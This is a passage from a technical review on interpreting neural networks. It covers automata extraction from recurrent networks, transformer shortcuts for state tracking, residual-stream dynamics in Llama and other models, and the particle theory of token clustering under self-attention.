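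One of Kolen's examples repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. An observer records A, B or C, depending on which third of the range the number is in. Two numbers that differ by 0.001 are about half the range apart after nine steps. The rule involves no chance, but the observer sees A followed sometimes by A and sometimes by B, and would conclude that the system behaves randomly. Kolen also ran a three-unit recurrent network from 1,000 starting states within a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step, the states lay on both sides of the boundary between the network's two outputs.

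Kolen's other objection is that the type of machine depends on the observer's choice of regions. Suppose that a dot moves around a circle at constant speed, and an observer notes at regular intervals whether it is on the right or the left. The record consists of runs of r's and l's whose lengths differ by at most one. If the dot can have any speed, the runs can be arbitrarily long, so a grammar for all possible records must be able to match two counts. Dividing the circle into three regions instead of two doesn't change the dot's motion, but the grammar must then match three counts, which takes a more powerful grammar and therefore a more powerful type of machine.

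The best reply to the first objection is a theorem Casey proved in 1996. As *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* reports it, a recurrent network that robustly learns a regular language (one that a finite automaton can recognise) must organise its state space to correspond to the automaton. The parity neuron shows why robustness matters. Like the flip-flop neuron, it shrinks small disturbances, so nearby states stay together, which they don't in Kolen's network. *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* gives some experimental support, since its networks trained only on short strings but often classified every test string correctly at lengths of up to 1,000, and they appeared to emulate finite automata. Casey's theorem doesn't apply to a network that has only roughly learned its language, such as the email network.

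Other researchers changed the networks. Das and Mozer built clustering into training so that distinct states form as the network learns, and *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* also modifies the network to make extraction easier. This produces better automata, but it doesn't show that ordinary networks work like automata. Kolen accepts extraction for engineering, where the network is only a means of designing an automaton and its internal dynamics don't matter once the automaton is extracted.

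L\* gives a good answer to the objection about regions. Every regular language has exactly one smallest automaton, apart from the names of its states, so two observers who agree on what counts as "accept" must arrive at the same one, however they divide the hidden states. The dot on the circle has no output of its own, which is why the observer could choose one. But this reply defines the automaton by the network's answers, so it doesn't show that the network goes through the same steps.

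### Same answers, different steps

An automaton agrees with a network in *behaviour* if the two give the same output for every string. Agreement in *internal steps* requires more. There must be a map $\varphi$ from hidden states to automaton states such that

$$\varphi(f(h, x)) = \delta(\varphi(h), x)$$

where $f$ is the network's update rule and $\delta$ is the automaton's table. In other words, updating the network and then reading off the state gives the same result as reading off the state and then updating the automaton. For the parity neuron, $\varphi$ is simply the sign of $h$. The equation also predicts what interventions do. Changing $h$ from 0.9 to −0.9 should reverse every later answer, and it does.

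Interventions are harder to interpret in transformers. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* grouped a transformer's activations into four clusters and replaced an activation with the average of another cluster. When the tokens made the source's hidden state easy to infer, the replacement moved the output much closer to what the new state would emit (the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, fell from 0.785 to 0.323). Inserting the average of a wrong cluster made the match worse than leaving the activation unchanged. The clusters therefore have some causal relevance, but the test measures only the output at the edited position, so it doesn't show that the new state also determines the next one.

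A transformer can reproduce an automaton without passing a state from token to token. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) explain how in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. Each token stands for a function that takes every state to the next one. In parity, a 0 means "keep" and a 1 means "swap". These functions can be combined in any grouping as long as their order stays the same. For the string 1011, one layer can combine the first pair into "swap" and the second pair into "keep", and the next layer combines these into "swap", which takes Even to Odd. Each layer doubles the number of tokens covered, so seven layers are enough for 100 tokens. Liu and colleagues prove that every finite automaton has such a shortcut, whose depth grows only logarithmically with the length of the string.

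Some automata need even less depth. For parity, one attention layer can count the 1s by averaging over all positions, and its MLP can determine whether the count is even. By the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, a large class of automata can be broken into parts that are either counters that wrap around (such as parity) or memories that a new input overwrites (such as the flip-flop). A transformer can simulate any automaton in this class at a depth that doesn't depend on the string's length. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar construction, with one block of layers for each part and a lookup table that turns the results so far into the next part's input. The main exceptions are automata that can rearrange five or more objects in arbitrary ways. For these, a fixed depth is impossible unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is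 false.

These proofs only show what weights can represent, so Liu and colleagues also trained transformers on 19 automata with strings of 100 symbols. On each automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy, although training was unstable. They didn't fully reverse-engineer the networks, but the errors on parity suggest that the networks were counting 1s. Accuracy depended on the number of 1s in the test string and fell when their proportion was unusual. Only about one in a thousand random 100-bit strings contains more than 65 ones, so the MLP had hardly any chance to learn whether such counts are even. An LSTM made no errors on these tests. The two-state automaton for parity describes the intended behaviour of both networks, but it doesn't keep a count, so it can't explain where the transformer fails.

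The transformers also stopped failing when Liu and colleagues trained them to write out the intermediate states and to favour recent tokens. The written text then serves as the state, and the transformer runs the automaton one step at a time. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) studies whether a transformer that starts training with such written steps can learn to do them internally, and how many layers that takes.

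### Tracking permutations

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) looked for these shortcuts in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of open language models. They trained the models to follow a sequence of rearrangements of three or five objects. Five objects have 120 possible orders, so the automaton has 120 states. The five-object task is also the hard case, where a fixed depth is probably not enough.

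Li and colleagues worked out how several possible algorithms would behave. A model that updated the state one token at a time could solve strings one token longer with each added layer, while one that combined rearrangements in pairs could solve strings twice as long. To tell these apart, they changed the first rearrangement in a string, then restored the original activations at one layer, from the first position up to some later one, and measured how far the restoration had to extend to recover the original answer. In a model that combines pairs, later layers have already moved the relevant information forward, so the restored stretch has to grow exponentially with depth. The researchers also trained linear probes to read the current order of the objects at each layer.

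Both tests supported doubling, and neither gave evidence of step-by-step updating. Some models combined the rearrangements directly, while others first computed whether the total number of swaps was even or odd (its parity), which rules out half of the possible orders, and then combined rearrangements in pairs to identify the order among the rest. The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, and training a model on parity first made it more likely to learn the second method.

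Li and colleagues caution that these signs are necessary for each algorithm but not sufficient, so the models may do something more complicated that produces the same signs. The tests also cover only permutations, and language models may track the situations in a story differently.

Even so, the results give the symbolic position some support. Li and colleagues knew what to look for because the automaton's transition functions can be combined in pairs, and the number of swaps was worth probing because it is a property of the automaton's states. But the two groups of models fail differently, even though the automaton is the same for both. All the models were accurate up to about the length of their training strings and then deteriorated sharply. In the models that combine rearrangements directly, accuracy on the order and on its parity fell at the same length. In the others, parity stayed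 accurate on longer strings, so over some range of lengths they gave the wrong order with the right parity.

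## Does a transformer's depth behave like time?

The transformers that tracked permutations passed a state from layer to layer at each position, in the residual stream, but passed none from token to token. If layers can be treated as time steps, the methods developed for recurrent networks might also work on transformers.

With $f_\ell$ standing for everything that layer $\ell$ adds, the rule is

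$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell)$$

This has the same form as Euler's method, the simplest numerical way to solve a differential equation $dh/dt = f(h,t)$. The method calculates the current rate of change and takes a short step of length $\Delta t$ in that direction:

$$h(t+\Delta t) = h(t) + \Delta t\, f(h(t), t)$$

When $\Delta t = 1$, the two rules match. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (Kayal and Dashti, 2026) traces this reading to work on deep networks from 2017 and 2018. Later researchers applied it to transformers, sometimes by treating the tokens as interacting particles.

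Depth is hard to treat as time because each layer has its own weights, so the rule that updates the state changes at every step. A model like Llama 3.1 8B also takes only 32 steps. Sussillo and Barak's search for fixed points assumes a single rule, but layer 8 of a transformer may well move a state that layer 7 leaves unchanged.

A changing rule doesn't always destroy the structure. Suppose that the self-weight of the flip-flop neuron alternated between 2 and 1.25. Its positive fixed point would jump between 0.957 and 0.71, so no positive state could stay put. But a positive state would settle into alternating between about 0.93 and 0.82, small disturbances would still shrink, and the neuron would keep its bit. Other systems behave much worse. Take two linear rules:

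$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Repeating either layer alone eventually brings every state to zero, but alternating the two makes almost every disturbance grow about 4.5-fold per pair of steps. So even a complete list of each layer's own attractors wouldn't show how the whole stack behaves.

Step size also affects how closely discrete updates follow a continuous equation. For the equation $dh/dt = -h$, a state that starts at 1 should reach 0.37 at time 1. Ten Euler steps of 0.1 give 0.35, but one step of length 1 gives 0. The usual check is to halve the step size and see whether the answer changes, but a trained transformer has no intermediate layers between its existing ones to use for this check.

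### Llama's path through 64 sublayers

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) studied the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B roughly the way neuroscientists study recordings from a population of neurons. They tracked its 4,096 coordinates, which they call units, across 64 "sublayers", recording before attention and before the MLP in each of the 32 layers. They took these recordings at the last token of each of 1,000 short Wikipedia passages.

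A unit's values at successive sublayers were strongly correlated across passages, with correlations above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and higher in later ones. The state also grew in size, and it moved further per step in the later layers. Fernando and Guitchounts found this continuity surprising because nothing in the theory of transformers gives individual coordinates of the residual stream a special role.

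Addition alone would produce much of this, though, because it acts on each coordinate separately. If a layer adds random values unrelated to the state, with a standard deviation $s$ times the state's, the correlation between old and new values is $1/\sqrt{1+s^2}$. Even a large update, with $s = 0.75$, gives a correlation of 0.8. If every layer adds an equally large random update, the state follows a random walk, and the correlation between the states after $n$ and $n+1$ updates is $\sqrt{n/(n+1)}$. This rises from 0.71 at $n = 1$ to 0.95 at $n = 10$ and 0.99 at $n = 63$. The state also grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$.

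The second result is that unit activations follow rotating paths across layers. For each unit, Fernando and Guitchounts plotted the activation's rate of change across layers against the activation itself, then counted how many times the path's direction of travel turned through a full circle. Units averaged 10.74 turns, compared with about zero when the layers were in random order. The researchers describe these paths as resembling unstable periodic orbits, which are closed loops that nearby states move away from.

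But almost any fluctuating sequence rotates when plotted on these axes. The point moves right when the rate of change is positive and left when it is negative, so a value that merely goes up and down traces clockwise loops. For a random walk of 64 points with independent, normally distributed steps, and the rate of change taken from the neighbours on either side, the direction turns clockwise by about 64° per step on average. Over 62 changes of direction, that adds up to about 11 turns, almost exactly the measured number.

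The shuffled control does not account for this. Its count of nearly zero turns suggests that each activation kept its original rate of change after shuffling, which breaks the link between the two axes. If the rates had been recalculated, even the shuffled sequence should have rotated many times. A random walk would have been a better control, and against one, the 10.74 turns are no evidence of organised rotation.

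### Moving the state to another place

The third experiment is more interesting because the researchers intervened on the model's state. They found the two directions along which the activations varied most (the first two principal components) and laid a grid, typically ten by ten, over the plane those directions span. They then replaced the model's state with each grid point and tracked how the following layers changed it. They did this at several depths for one prompt, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that."

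After moves at layers 7, 15 or 23, the paths returned fairly close to the original. Moves at layer 0 gave erratic results, and those at layer 31 gave worse ones. The paper's abstract places the attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers, which fits layer 7 but not layer 0, where recovery failed.

If the layers added the same vectors whatever the state, a displaced path would run parallel to the original and never get closer to it. The recovery in the middle layers therefore suggests that some updates push against the displacement. Similarly, in experiments by Balcells and colleagues, later layers sometimes undid an edit to a belief. Activations are smaller at layer 0 than at later layers, so moving the same distance on the grid is a much larger relative change there, which may explain part of the difference between depths. A move at layer 31 also leaves only one layer in which to recover.

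These results support little more than partial correction of some large displacements. They don't meet the definition of an attractor, which requires nearby states to return after a *small* disturbance. The replacement keeps two coordinates and sets the other 4,094 dimensions to their averages, so even the grid point closest to the original state may be a large change. The researchers also followed the paths only within the plane. If a layer rotated the displacement out of the plane, the plot would show a full recovery even though the state was still as far from the original as before. And because the experiment used only one prompt, it can't show whether different inputs keep separate paths, as the bits of a flip-flop do, or all drift towards the same one.

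### Motion with and without position

A smooth flow should keep roughly the same direction from one step to the next. *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) appears to report the opposite. Across more than 25,000 reasoning texts from two Llama models, the cosine similarity between successive displacements averaged about −0.4, which Anderson interprets as an oscillation between attention and feed-forward layers.

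However, the steps in this measurement run from one generated token to the next. Anderson recorded only the final layer, so we can't tell from the result whether the state zigzags through depth. A similar value can also arise without oscillation. If $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ are unrelated points, the displacements $h_2 - h_1$ and $h_3 - h_2$ share $h_2$ with opposite signs, so in high dimensions their cosine similarity is about −0.5. The reported value is slightly closer to zero. The same measure would be useful between layers, because a solver taking small steps should score near 1 and unrelated updates near 0.

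*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) tests whether a detector can pick the correct answer to a question from how the model's state moves from layer to layer. A detector trained on the ARC-Challenge science questions, using only the displacements between layers, chose correctly 62.2% of the time. A linear classifier on the state at one middle layer reached 68.6%. Combining the displacements with a coarse and a finer description of the state's position raised accuracy to 74.2%. On benchmarks not used in training, this combination beat displacements alone by 7 to 12 points.

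The paper concludes that motion "under-determines the computation". This is a fair warning against summarising a layer by its speed or direction, but it hardly counts against a dynamical explanation, in which a rule derives the motion from the state. The conclusion is also somewhat too strong. The displacements up to any layer add up to the state there minus the original token embedding, so a detector given all of them lacks only the embedding. The experiment shows that the detector used the displacements poorly, but it doesn't test what information Llama itself uses.

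### The Jacobian of each layer

In a follow-up, *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the exact Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They did the same for an untrained OLMo, a much better control than shuffling layers because it keeps the architecture and changes only the weights.

In all three models, about 98% of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs, which Fernando and Guitchounts take as a sign that trained transformers process information by rotation. But nearly 99% of the eigenvalues of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent normal random numbers are also complex (only about 51 are real, on average), so the proportion doesn't distinguish a trained layer from a random matrix.

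A more informative measure is how far a Jacobian is from being *normal*, or having perpendicular eigenvectors. On a scale where 0 is normal, the scores for Llama's layers fell from 0.91 near the bottom of the network to 0.47 near the top. The paper calls the early layers near-pure rotators, but a pure rotation is normal and would score 0. It is safer to say that the early layers take in some directions and write to quite different ones. In the untrained OLMo, every layer after the first was nearly symmetric, and training moved the early and middle layers furthest from symmetry.

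Non-normality makes eigenvalues a poor guide to stability. Both eigenvalues of the matrix $A$ above are 0.5, but $A$ turns the disturbance $(0, 1)$ into $(2, 0.5)$, which is about twice as long. A recurrent network would apply $A$ repeatedly, so the disturbance would eventually shrink, whereas a transformer applies each layer only once. In Llama's layers 5 to 19, only 17–30% of the eigenvalues were larger than 1 in magnitude, so most modes appear to shrink. That would fit the recoveries at layers 7 and 15, but the eigenvalues alone don't show that a disturbance shrinks as it passes through these layers.

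If each layer were one small step of Euler's method, its Jacobian $J$ would be close to the identity matrix $I$, and the ratio $\|J - I\| / \|J\|$ would be near 0. In the same data, Llama's ratio fell from 0.963 in the early layers to 0.518 in the late ones. The layers are therefore large steps, especially the early ones, where the data give little support to the idea of a continuous flow.

Multiplying the Jacobians together shows how a disturbance at the bottom would affect the top. The researchers measured the effective rank, $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the $i$-th squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. A singular value is the factor by which a matrix stretches one of its input directions. The effective rank was about 436 for Llama's last layer alone and 6.7 for the product of all its layers. In OLMo, training cut the effective rank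 of the full product from about 326 to 42, so the narrowing is mostly learned.

Fernando and Guitchounts say that only about seven of the 4,096 directions survive the pass through the layers, but this number can't show strong contraction because it measures effective rank. If a product of Jacobians stretched seven directions 1,000-fold and left the other 4,089 unchanged, its effective rank would be 7.1 even though nothing had shrunk. A low effective rank means that a few directions dominate, while an attractor requires disturbances to shrink. The Jacobians also come from running each layer alone on a single token, with no other tokens to attend to, so they leave out most of what attention does in a real text.

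### One linear rule for all layers

Koopman analysis describes a nonlinear system by a linear rule. It achieves this by following functions of the state as well as the state itself. For a rule $F$ and any function $g$, the Koopman operator $\mathcal{K}$ gives the value that $g$ will have one step later:

$$(\mathcal{K}g)(h) = g(F(h))$$

For example, suppose that $x$ becomes $0.9x$ and $y$ becomes $0.5y + x^2$. The square makes the rule nonlinear. But $x^2$ itself becomes $0.81x^2$, so the three quantities $x$, $y$ and $x^2$ together follow a linear rule with eigenvalues 0.9, 0.5 and 0.81. Most systems need infinitely many functions for this to work exactly. In practice, researchers choose a finite set, often just the coordinates of the state, and find the matrix $K$ that minimises

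$$\sum \|h_{\ell+1} - K h_\ell\|^2$$

over many recorded transitions. The eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $K$ then describe modes, as a Jacobian's do.

Kayal and Dashti fitted one such matrix across all 36 layers of Qwen2.5-3B, separately for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Using the same matrix for every layer tests fairly directly whether depth follows a single rule. The matrix explained none of the variance at the first step, from the embeddings into the network, then 35% and 48% at the next two steps, about 99% from there to layer 33, and 73% at the last step. Six other models had a similar profile.

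The 99% is less impressive than it looks, because a prediction that is off by 10% of the state's size still explains 99% of the variance. Most of the next state is also the old state carried forward. In a comparison on five subjects, predicting no change gave an average error of 0.245. The fitted matrix reduced it to 0.190, which is a real improvement but leaves more than three-quarters of the error. Kayal and Dashti also note that their linear fit beat a nonlinear one. But the best nonlinear fit had an error of 0.64, far worse than predicting no change, so the comparison is better evidence about that fitting method than about the network.

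The modes carry information about a prompt's subject. When the researchers compared subjects by their 50 strongest modes, a subject's nearest neighbour belonged to the same broad category 72% of the time, against 24% by chance. Two halves of a subject's prompts also gave matching sets of modes in 97% of cases. But the researchers did not test whether each subject's average activation, which involves no dynamics, would sort the subjects just as well, and they did not change any mode to see its effect.

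Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, want to know whether such modes belong to the model or to the method that finds them. They treat what attention brings in from other positions as an outside input $u_\ell$ and write the rule as

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + u_\ell + m(h_\ell + u_\ell)$$

where $m$ is the MLP. They then prove that, under their assumptions, estimates of the Koopman eigenvalues converge at a rate of $1/\sqrt{M}$ for $M$ samples, so four times the data halves the error. On Qwen3-8B-Base the measured exponent was −0.506, very close to the predicted −0.5. Sparse autoencoders have no such guarantee, and retraining one on the same activations can give noticeably different features.

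However, $m$ has no layer index in this equation, so the theory assumes that $m$ is the same at every layer, which is the point in dispute. Reliable estimates don't justify this assumption, just as estimating the slope of a line fitted to a curve more precisely doesn't show that the curve is straight. Dhor and Chen report that on the indirect-object task that Wang and colleagues used for GPT-2 small, Koopman modes predicted the effects of deletions better than random directions but worse than ordinary principal components. They conclude that the eigenvalues identify a model but don't give a readable account of what it computes.

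### Transformers that loop

In a looped transformer the main objection disappears. The model applies the same block again and again, often with the embedded input $e$ supplied each time:

$$h_{k+1} = F(h_k, e)$$

For a given prompt, $F$ is now one fixed rule and $k$ counts time steps. Fixed points are therefore well defined, though different prompts can have different ones. Researchers can search for them as Sussillo and Barak did. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian at a fixed point are a reliable guide to its stability, because the model applies that same Jacobian repeatedly.

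Under the attractor account, doubling the number of loops should leave the answer unchanged if the state has settled by the last loop. The answer may change or get worse if the state is cycling or still drifting. An ordinary transformer can't be used to test this prediction.

Some engineers want loops that settle. Fernando and Guitchounts cite two examples from 2026. *Parcae*, by Prairie and colleagues, studies scaling laws for stable looped language models, and Godin's *SCORE* replaces stacked layers with a contractive recurrence, which brings states closer together. Finding attractors in such a model would be good evidence about that model but not about Llama, whose designers didn't impose a shared rule across layers and whose training didn't require one.

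### Measuring whether disturbances shrink

For an ordinary transformer, the definition of an attractor suggests a fairly simple experiment. Add a small disturbance to the residual stream at layer $\ell$, run the rest of the model, and compare the disturbed state $h'$ with the original at every later layer $m$, using all 4,096 dimensions:

$$r_m = \frac{\|h'_m - h_m\|}{\|h'_\ell - h_\ell\|}$$

If the layers added their original updates again, $r_m$ would stay at exactly 1. If $r_m$ fell well below 1 for many prompts and nearly all small disturbances, that would mean the network corrects errors. The distance has to be absolute because, when the state triples in length, the relative size of the disturbance falls to a third even if nothing corrects it.

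A random disturbance puts only about 0.2% of its squared length into any given seven directions, so it could miss moderate growth in the few that dominate Llama's Jacobians. The experiment should test those directions separately. It should also test differences between real activations, which Fernando and Guitchounts suggest as a more realistic disturbance than their grid, and repeat every test on the untrained model.

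Attention complicates the result because a damaged position can recover by copying from intact ones. To distinguish copying from correction within the position, a researcher could hold the incoming attention outputs at their original values or disturb every position at once. A recovery that disappears under both conditions would be copying, much like rereading the flip-flop's bit from the token where it was written.

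The last comparison is between different prompts. Suppose a disturbance of length 1 shrinks to 0.1 while two prompts whose states are 20 apart stay about 20 apart. The layers would then be keeping each input on its own path, and "attractor-like" would be a reasonable description even though the rule changes at every step. If the prompts' states converged just as quickly, the same fall in $r_m$ would only mean that the layers were discarding information.

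## What the particle theory of attention predicts

The experiments on Llama followed the residual stream at one token, whereas *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) develops a theory of how all the tokens in a prompt move together. The theory treats each token as a particle on a sphere and depth as time. Each particle moves towards an attention-weighted average of all the particles. Similar equations describe oscillators that synchronise and people who influence one another's opinions, so proofs from those fields can be used here. The theory gives exact results for where tokens end up and how long they take to get there, but only for a much simplified transformer.

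### Tokens as particles

Let $x_i$ be the vector of token $i$, scaled to length 1, and let $n$ be the number of tokens. The equation is

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = P_{x_i}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n} A_{ij}\, x_j\Big), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta \langle x_i, x_j\rangle}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{\beta \langle x_i, x_k\rangle}}$$

The sum is the attention-weighted average of all tokens, including $x_i$ itself. The projection $P_{x_i}(y) = y - \langle x_i, y\rangle x_i$ removes the part of the average that points along $x_i$, so the token stays on the sphere as it moves. The number $\beta$ sets how selective attention is. At $\beta = 0$ every token gets equal weight, while at large $\beta$ a token gives nearly all its weight to itself and its closest neighbours.

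The equation leaves out most of a working language model:

| | In the theory | In Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value matrices | The identity matrix at every layer | Learned, and different at every layer |
| Attention heads | One | Many per layer |
| Feed-forward layers | None | One per layer |
| Which tokens a token attends to | All of them | Itself and earlier ones |
| Normalisation | Keeps the token itself at length 1 | Rescales what each sublayer reads, while the residual stream can grow |
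| Depth | Continuous | 32 layers |

### Two tokens on a circle

With two tokens on a circle, separated by an angle $\delta$, the equation becomes simple enough to follow by hand. Each token gives the other a weight of $1/(1+e^{\beta(1-\cos\delta)})$ and keeps the rest for itself. The projection removes the token's own contribution, and the other token's contribution has length $\sin\delta$ along the circle. Both tokens move, so

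$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} = -\frac{2\sin\delta}{1+e^{\beta(1-\cos\delta)}}$$

The angle therefore shrinks from any starting value below 180°. At 90°, the rate is −0.538 radians per unit of time for $\beta = 1$ but only about −0.00025 for $\beta = 9$. Shrinking from 90° to 10° takes about 2.9 units of time for $\beta = 1$ and about 465 for $\beta = 9$. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023) count one layer as one unit of time in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*. Starting from 90°, 32 layers would then bring the two tokens together at $\beta = 1$ but reduce the angle between them by only about half a degree at $\beta = 9$.

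$\beta$ hardly affects how fast nearby tokens approach each other. Tokens 10° apart approach at 0.17 radians per unit of time for $\beta = 1$ and 0.16 for $\beta = 9$. At $\beta = 9$, this is about 650 times as fast as tokens 90° apart. In a larger set of tokens, neighbours quickly merge into groups, which then barely move. This is called *metastability*, because the arrangement looks permanent for a long time but eventually changes. In fixed-point analysis, the separated groups form a slow point.

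### One cluster in the end

The main theorem shows that on spheres in three or more dimensions, all tokens converge to a single point for any $\beta \ge 0$ and almost every starting arrangement. Geshkovski and colleagues credit the result to earlier research on synchronisation. Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, reports that a later proof covers the circle too.

The proof uses an energy that rises as the tokens move:

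$$E = \frac{1}{2\beta n^2}\sum_{i,j} e^{\beta\langle x_i, x_j\rangle}$$

The energy is largest when all tokens coincide. Every other arrangement at rest is a saddle, meaning that some small change would raise the energy. For example, two tokens exactly opposite each other stay where they are, but the slightest displacement starts them moving toward each other. Only a negligible set of starting arrangements ends at a saddle. The single cluster is therefore an attractor in the strict sense, which nobody has shown for the partial recoveries in Llama.

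Taken literally, the theorem means that a deep enough network erases every difference between its tokens. Geshkovski and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't match practice, and they propose metastability as the explanation. In 2023 they had simulations but no proof. In the simulations on the circle, the tokens settled temporarily into two clusters at $\beta = 4$ and three at $\beta = 9$.

Rigollet reviews the proofs that followed. If the tokens start in well-separated groups, each group tightens within a time proportional to $\beta$, and the groups then persist for a time that grows exponentially with $\beta$. For very large $\beta$, the closest pair of groups merges while the others stay in place, then the next closest pair merges, and so on. Two groups separated by an angle $\delta$ take a time roughly proportional to $e^{\beta(1-\cos\delta)}$ to merge. At $\beta = 9$, this factor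 is about 90 for groups 60° apart and about 8,100 for groups 90° apart. The theory therefore predicts the order of the mergers as well as the final result.

### A density in place of tokens

With many tokens, it can be easier to follow their density on the sphere than each token separately. This is the *mean-field limit*. If $\mu$ is the density, it changes according to

$$\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial t} + \mathrm{div}(\mu\, v) = 0, \qquad v(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\nabla \log \int e^{\beta\langle x, y\rangle}\, d\mu(y)$$

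In the equation on the left, tokens move but never appear or vanish. The integral in the velocity $v$ is the token density blurred over a width of about $1/\sqrt{\beta}$ radians. Each token climbs towards a peak of this blurred density, as in mean shift, a standard clustering algorithm.

A narrower blur leaves more peaks, which helps explain why the number of temporary clusters depends on $\beta$. In an analysis that Rigollet cites, which starts from an almost uniform density, the number of clusters that form first is proportional to $\sqrt{\beta}$. Increasing $\beta$ from 4 to 9 should then raise the number by half, and the simulations on the circle went from two clusters to three. This is encouraging but weak evidence because each count comes from one random start.

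The density can be a poor substitute for the tokens in high dimensions. Geshkovski and colleagues give a bound on the error, which starts with how well the tokens sample the density and then grows exponentially with depth. For random tokens in $d$ dimensions, the starting error shrinks only as $n^{-1/(d-1)}$. In 128 dimensions, halving it takes $2^{127}$ times as many tokens. (Other ways of measuring the error avoid this problem in some cases.)

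The choice of limit can also change the conclusion. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) takes the number of tokens and the number of dimensions to infinity together, in a similar model where tokens don't attend to themselves. In this limit, a great many clustered arrangements are fixed points instead of temporary stages. Small $\beta$ still makes all tokens alike, but above a threshold they form many small clusters. A real prompt has a finite number of tokens and passes through a few dozen layers, so we can't tell from either the infinite-depth or the infinite-size limit which description is closer to what happens in practice.

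### Normalisation and long prompts

The theory makes its most practical predictions about design choices. In the basic equation, normalisation comes after each attention step (post-norm). GPT and Llama normalise before each step (pre-norm), so the residual stream can grow. Let $\varepsilon$ be 1 minus the cosine similarity between two tokens, which is 0 when they point the same way. Rigollet finds that $\varepsilon$ eventually falls like $e^{-2t}$ with post-norm and like $1/t^2$ with pre-norm.

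Tokens converge more slowly under pre-norm because their vectors grow longer. Once the tokens nearly agree, each pre-norm layer adds almost the same vector to all of them, so their length grows roughly as $t$. A step of fixed size turns a longer vector by a smaller angle, which gives $d\varepsilon/dt = -2\varepsilon/t$, so $\varepsilon \propto 1/t^2$. Leaving constants aside, at $t = 32$ pre-norm keeps about a thousandth of the original difference between tokens and post-norm about $10^{-28}$. Rigollet sees this as support for the practical view that pre-norm makes better use of depth.

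Long prompts push in the other direction. Suppose that every pair of tokens has cosine similarity $\rho$. A token gives itself a score weight of $e^\beta$ and the others about $n e^{\beta\rho}$ in total. Its own weight dominates only if

$$\beta > \frac{\ln n}{1-\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the threshold is about 13.8 for a thousand tokens and 27.6 for a million. Rigollet reports that, in the limit of very long prompts, a single attention layer gives all its outputs the same direction below the threshold and leaves the similarities unchanged above it. Exactly at the threshold, a similarity of 0.5 rises to 0.8. The review lists Qwen among the systems that scale attention with $\ln n$ for this reason. The arithmetic is the same as for dilution in the flip-flop task.

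### Loosening the assumptions

Some of the simplifications matter less than they seem to. Geshkovski and colleagues prove that if all tokens start in one hemisphere and the value matrix is the identity, the tokens merge for any query and key matrices. Random tokens always start in one hemisphere when there are at least as many dimensions as tokens. So in this setting, which tokens are attended to affects how fast the tokens merge, but not the final result.

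The value matrix matters much more, as *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* shows for a version without normalisation. Tokens can grow without limit in this version, so the theorems describe rescaled positions. With an identity value matrix, the tokens converge to the boundary of a polytope, and in simulations to a few of its corners, which act as "leaders" for the rest. If the value matrix has a single largest eigenvalue that is real and positive, and the queries and keys satisfy a further condition, the tokens approach at most three parallel hyperplanes. This is a much weaker kind of clustering, because in 128 dimensions it limits one coordinate to at most three values and does not constrain the other 127.

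Other value matrices prevent the tokens from coming to rest. On the circle, a value matrix that rotates every vector by 90° keeps tokens moving forever, even after they have clustered. *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems* (2026) studies systems that break the conditions behind the energy argument and finds recurring motion. Some of its examples need only constant matrices and tokens confined to ellipses, which real normalisation allows because it multiplies each coordinate by a trained factor. The paper also notes that tokens can still cluster when the energy argument's conditions fail.

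A second head can stop two tokens from merging. Suppose that one head has $\beta = 0$ and an identity value matrix, while another has $\beta = 9$ and a value matrix of −2 times the identity, so that it repels. Then the angle between two tokens changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} = -2\sin\delta\left(\frac12 - \frac{2}{1+e^{9(1-\cos\delta)}}\right)$$

The bracket is zero at about 29°. Tokens closer than this move apart and tokens farther apart move together, so the pair settles at this angle and never merges. *Nonlinear diffusion limit of non-local interactions on a sphere* (2025) argues that such a mix of local repulsion and global attraction is a reasonable model for transformers that process language.

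Feed-forward layers remain the largest gap in the theory. Geshkovski and colleagues simulated a version with a small feed-forward network and still saw clustering. The tokens approached three hyperplanes with one choice of network and collapsed to zero with two others. But their network processes the pull between tokens, whereas an MLP in a real transformer processes each token's own vector and can therefore magnify a small difference between two tokens. When the angle $\delta$ between two tokens is near zero, attention shrinks it at a rate of $\delta$ per unit of time, so an MLP that widened it at twice that rate would turn the single cluster from an attractor into a repeller.

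*Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) extends the theory to models like GPT, where tokens don't attend to later ones. With identity matrices, the first token attends only to itself, so it stays in place. The second moves towards it at half the rate in the two-token formula, and both end up where the first started. If that held for a long prompt in a real model, the first token would determine the final position of every later token, whatever the text was about.

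### What ALBERT's tokens do

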